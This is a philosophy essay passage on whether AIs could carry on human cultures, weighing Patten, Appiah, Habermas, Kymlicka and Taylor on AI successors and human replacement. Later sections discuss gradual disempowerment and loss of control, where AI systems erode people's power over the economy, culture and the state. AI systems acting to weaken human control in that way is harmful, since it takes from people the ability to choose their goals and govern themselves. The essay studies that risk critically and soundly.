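The criteria of content, socialization and descent usually give the same result for human children, but for AIs they often conflict.

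AIs can preserve the content of a culture well where people have written it down or recorded it, but they do less well with practices that require a body or a mortal life. For example, an AI can explain the rules of Ramadan in detail but cannot fast, and it can recite a prayer for the dead but has never lost anyone. An AI might therefore preserve much of a tradition built on legal commentary and very little of one built on hunting, cooking and nursing children.

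On Patten's criterion, whether AI successors would continue a culture depends on who brings them up. If a Cree school board chose the stories an AI learned from, corrected its mistakes and decided when it was ready to teach, existing members would have controlled its upbringing. They would have had no control if a company in California had trained it on every Cree text it could find. The company's AI would resemble the converts who taught themselves a dying culture from films and grammar books.

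Patten's definition of a distinct culture relies on a separate upbringing, and a single AI model trained on a hundred languages has had only one upbringing. By this standard, it does not belong to two cultures even if it speaks Cree to one person and French to another. People who wanted AIs to carry on Cree culture as something separate would have to bring up some AIs apart from the rest, much as a minority seeks its own schools.

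AIs fail Appiah's condition of descent unless people come to regard them as offspring, as Moravec did. The paid strangers on Appiah's Pacific island also fail it, but unlike AIs, they are human.

| Carrier | Content | Socialization | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that a foreign company trained on recorded texts | Partly preserved | Broken | Broken |
| AI that members brought up themselves, apart from other AIs | Partly preserved | Continuous | Broken |
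| Human children brought up mostly by the foreign company's AI | May be preserved | Broken | Continuous |
| Human children brought up by members with help from the members' own AI | Preserved | Continuous | Continuous |

These entries are also inferences. If a foreign company's AI brought up a people's children, Patten would have to say that the culture had ended, even if the children spoke their grandparents' language perfectly. On his view, a people could therefore lose its culture to AIs while its population was growing.

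### When AIs carry the culture better

If a culture has interests of its own, replacing its human members with AIs might serve those interests. Suppose that three hundred elderly people speak a language and their grandchildren do not want to learn it. AI speakers would not move to the city for work or forget the names of plants. If AIs count as members of the culture, it would be more secure with ten million of them than with the three hundred people. Someone who cared only about the culture's interests might even prefer AIs to grandchildren who were willing to learn, because the grandchildren might later stop speaking the language.

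The writers closest to the group-interest view could resist this conclusion in different ways. Newman thinks individual well-being is what ultimately matters, so the AI speakers' success would count only if an AI's life can go well or badly. McDonald could say that the AIs are not a group unless they understand themselves as bound to one another by common norms. Jovanović has fewer grounds to object, since he thinks a group's value does not depend on its members' well-being, but he might deny that speakers made to order belong to the kind of group that exists before the law recognizes it.

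The group-interest view also does not specify which group's interest should prevail. Humanity is a group too, and human extinction would be a disaster for it, even if Cree and French had more speakers than ever. Anyone who thinks that both humanity and its cultures have interests needs a way to weigh them. The arguments about Quebec do not provide one, because saving French there never threatened humanity.

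Most people would probably take this result as a reason to doubt that cultures have interests. They want French to last because they want people to speak it, so replacing the people to save the language seems to defeat the purpose. A defender of the group-interest view can answer that intuitions about AI speakers are unreliable because nobody has met any who clearly belong to a community. But the view largely depends on the intuition that a language's extinction harms something besides its speakers, and that intuition could be unreliable too.

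### Whether an AI can decline its heritage

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Habermas repeats his objection to guaranteeing a culture's survival and adds that "nature reserves" for cultures are neither possible nor desirable. He therefore has no objection, for the heritage's own sake, if people stop having children and let their heritage lapse.

He would still have to ask how freely future couples had chosen to stay childless. Like the Montreal parents who chose English schools because of wages, they might do so because employers preferred AIs to anyone who needed parental leave, or because companies had designed artificial companions to be more agreeable than a spouse. Their choice would then be less free than the chosen ending requires.

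It is harder to say whether AIs could take over the heritage without raising the same objection. Habermas draws a relevant distinction in his book, which is mostly about parents who might one day choose their children's genes. Upbringing, he argues, works through communication. Parents have reasons for what they demand, and even if a small child cannot yet follow them, the grown child can examine and reject them. But a genetic program gives her nobody to argue with. She can interpret her parents' intention but cannot undo it, and she can never change places with the people who designed her.

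Habermas recognizes some limits to this argument. A girl whose parents selected her for musical talent may be delighted with it and feel no loss of freedom. People might even stop caring that somebody designed their genome. But he worries that parents cannot know in advance whether their child will agree with them, and that a child who disagrees has no way to answer. Critics reply that ambitious parents already shape children through tutors and training camps, and that the effects can be just as lasting.

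Training an AI is partly like raising a child and partly like programming. Like a child, the AI learns from examples, arguments and corrections, and it may later respond differently. But its makers also decide what it should value before it exists, and they can keep adjusting it until it has those values. If they made an AI that could never stop valuing French, they would be giving it a commitment it could not question.

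On Habermas's premises, the makers of such an AI cannot guarantee that it will continue the tradition. It might do so by accepting the heritage for its own reasons, but only if it is also able to refuse. If the makers remove that ability, they can guarantee that the AI keeps the heritage, but it does not continue the tradition, because nobody has convinced it of anything. Leaving a culture to machines would therefore not avoid the freedom objection.

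Habermas can defend this standard against the objection that it is too high even for humans. Many devout people could not imagine giving up their faith, but they had the chance to examine it, and some people raised in the same way do leave. He would have the same doubts about a human community that nobody could leave. Whether the makers would also wrong the AI is a separate question, because Habermas objects to programming on behalf of someone who has a life of her own to lead. If the AI has no such life, its makers do not wrong it, but they have only made an elaborate recording of the culture.

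### Culture made by and for AIs

In *Position*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named a process much like the drift "gradual disempowerment". They argue that steady improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seized power. People influence these systems partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but the systems also serve people because they need them. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, and it would lose that reason if AIs did the work and the fighting.

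The argument about culture has the same structure. Until recently, people made nearly all culture, passed it on and were its only audience. A lullaby lasted because parents liked singing it and babies fell asleep. AIs can now write songs, recommend them and teach them to children. If AIs also became the main audience, a song or an idea could spread widely whether or not it benefited people. People might be slow to notice, since a gradual change in songs and stories is less obvious than losing a job.

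*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, argues that cultural evolution carried on by AIs would be an existential risk. Culture can lead people to do things that biology and economics hardly explain, such as hauling large crosses to the tops of mountains in the Alps. But its influence has limits, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to leave too few people to pass them on. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would return and drive out the colonists, and tens of thousands starved.

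A belief that discourages having children can run out of believers. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy, and they dwindled to a handful once converts stopped coming. That limit might not apply to beliefs that AIs carried, because AIs could promote the ideal of a childless life indefinitely without reducing their own numbers.

The old limit was never very reliable, however. Dueling and tobacco lasted for centuries among people they killed. People have also given up harmful customs through reflection, and they could do so again. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the literature on gradual disempowerment, gives a more general reason to doubt the scenario, pointing out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. Chip factories and power grids need a stable society around them, and voters who were losing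 their livelihoods might intervene early. The drift is therefore far from certain, but it only has to be possible for the positions to apply to it.

### Judging the drift

The member-based view supports a much stronger complaint about the drift than about the chosen ending. The drift would put humans in much the same position as Kymlicka's national minorities. Courts, markets and media would still operate, but at a speed and in a form that suited AIs. A man of fifty might find, like Misael in Boca Manu, that his skills were worthless. Kymlicka's premises would support external protections for humans, such as courts with human judges and a guaranteed share of public money for institutions that people run. This argument concerns people alive during the drift, so it requires no view on whether humanity should last.

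Taylor's premises would let a government act before anyone's needs went unmet, for instance by setting quotas for human teachers and human-made broadcasting, as many countries already do for domestic programs. Acting early matters because a survival policy needs a government that still answers to its citizens. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, humanity can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. A group can lose control by becoming unable to come together and choose its goals, and it could then no longer pursue its culture's survival or any other common goal.

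The freedom objection counted against government action in Quebec, but in the drift toward replacement by AI it would often support it, because people would be losing a way of life they never had a real chance to keep or refuse. Habermas would object that people were gradually losing their standing as citizens who can argue about how to run their society, even if every traditional custom survived. The lack of a decision would not be enough for him to object, since he accepts the disappearance of the farm laborers' way of life, which nobody voted for either. The laborers' grandchildren became citizens of the society that replaced the old one and could argue about how to run it.

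*Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, Appiah's October 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, suggests a related concern. He calls culture "a relay system for intelligence," in which each generation inherits what earlier ones learned and adds to it. He is fairly relaxed about most of the skills that machines make unnecessary. Some only need to be kept alive somewhere, which is why the United States Naval Academy resumed teaching sailors basic navigation by the stars in case satellite signals fail. He worries much more about "constitutive de-skilling," the erosion of capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, and writes that handing those over to machines would be "to offload ourselves."

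Appiah writes about how people use AI, not about whether it should succeed them, so his view of the drift toward replacement has to be inferred. A few dozen experts might keep an old language or craft in reserve, as the navy does with navigation by the stars, but nobody can keep judgment in reserve for someone else. The freedom objection assumes that people can examine their heritage and decide whether to accept it. If they came to choose from whatever answers an AI offered them, they might still accept or reject their culture, but the choice would mean much less.

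On the group-interest view, the verdict depends on whether the AIs are members of the old groups. If they are not, the drift toward replacement harms French culture as soon as francophones lose control over how their children grow up. If they are, French culture may only have changed, even if the last human francophones dislike the result. Those francophones would then have no complaint on behalf of their culture, even under a theory meant to protect peoples.

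### The self-understanding of the species

Habermas does not treat humanity as simply a larger culture. He distinguishes moral questions, about what is equally good for everyone, from ethical questions, about who people are and how they want to live. Nations may reasonably answer ethical questions differently, as they do on nuclear energy, and philosophers should not answer for them. The survival of French in Quebec is largely an ethical question.

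Habermas makes an exception when the self-understanding of the whole species is at stake. He writes that such questions concern "not culture, which is different everywhere," but the picture of the human being that underlies every culture. He thinks the major religions and humanist traditions, despite their disagreements, support at least the idea that people are responsible for their own lives and owe one another equal respect. Without that idea, people could still follow rules, but they would have no reason to see themselves as bound by them. He says that life in a moral void would not be worth living, but he calls this an ethical judgment and does not claim to prove that people must want to live morally.

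Habermas also comments briefly on AI in the book, mentioning engineers who foresee autonomous robots that will make flesh-and-blood humans an outdated model, doomed to extinction. He dismisses talk of the robots' superior intelligence as "adolescent speculations," and leaves open whether such visions are fantasies or serious predictions. They interest him as examples of ideas that could lead people to stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do.

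So he wants to protect a way of understanding oneself rather than the existence of the species. The last generation in the chosen ending could treat one another as equals and take responsibility for their lives until the end, so his argument gives no clear reason to condemn their decision. It would give one if they had stopped having children because they thought of themselves as obsolete equipment. His argument is strongest against the drift, in which people might come to see themselves that way without anyone having argued for it. All of this is inferred, since he was writing mainly about genetic engineering.

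It is also unclear whether AIs could keep a moral community going after humans were gone. Habermas says that dignity arises among beings who can place one another under obligations, and this description does not exclude AIs by definition. But he also explains morality as protection for creatures with frail bodies who depend on others in childhood, illness and old age. An AI that could be copied and restored might not need that protection, although it could still depend on others for electricity, repairs and company.

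*Ruptured formalism*, a critique in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, objects that Habermas suddenly discovers limits to the restraint he had always urged on philosophers. Taylor could add to the objection by asking why a state may protect the self-understanding of a species but not that of Quebecers. Habermas has a good answer, which is that francophones who lose French can still argue with one another as equals in English, while people who no longer see themselves as responsible have nothing to replace that self-understanding. But this answer justifies protecting only what every moral community needs, so it gives no reason to prefer human successors to AIs that held one another responsible and could reject what humans had left them.
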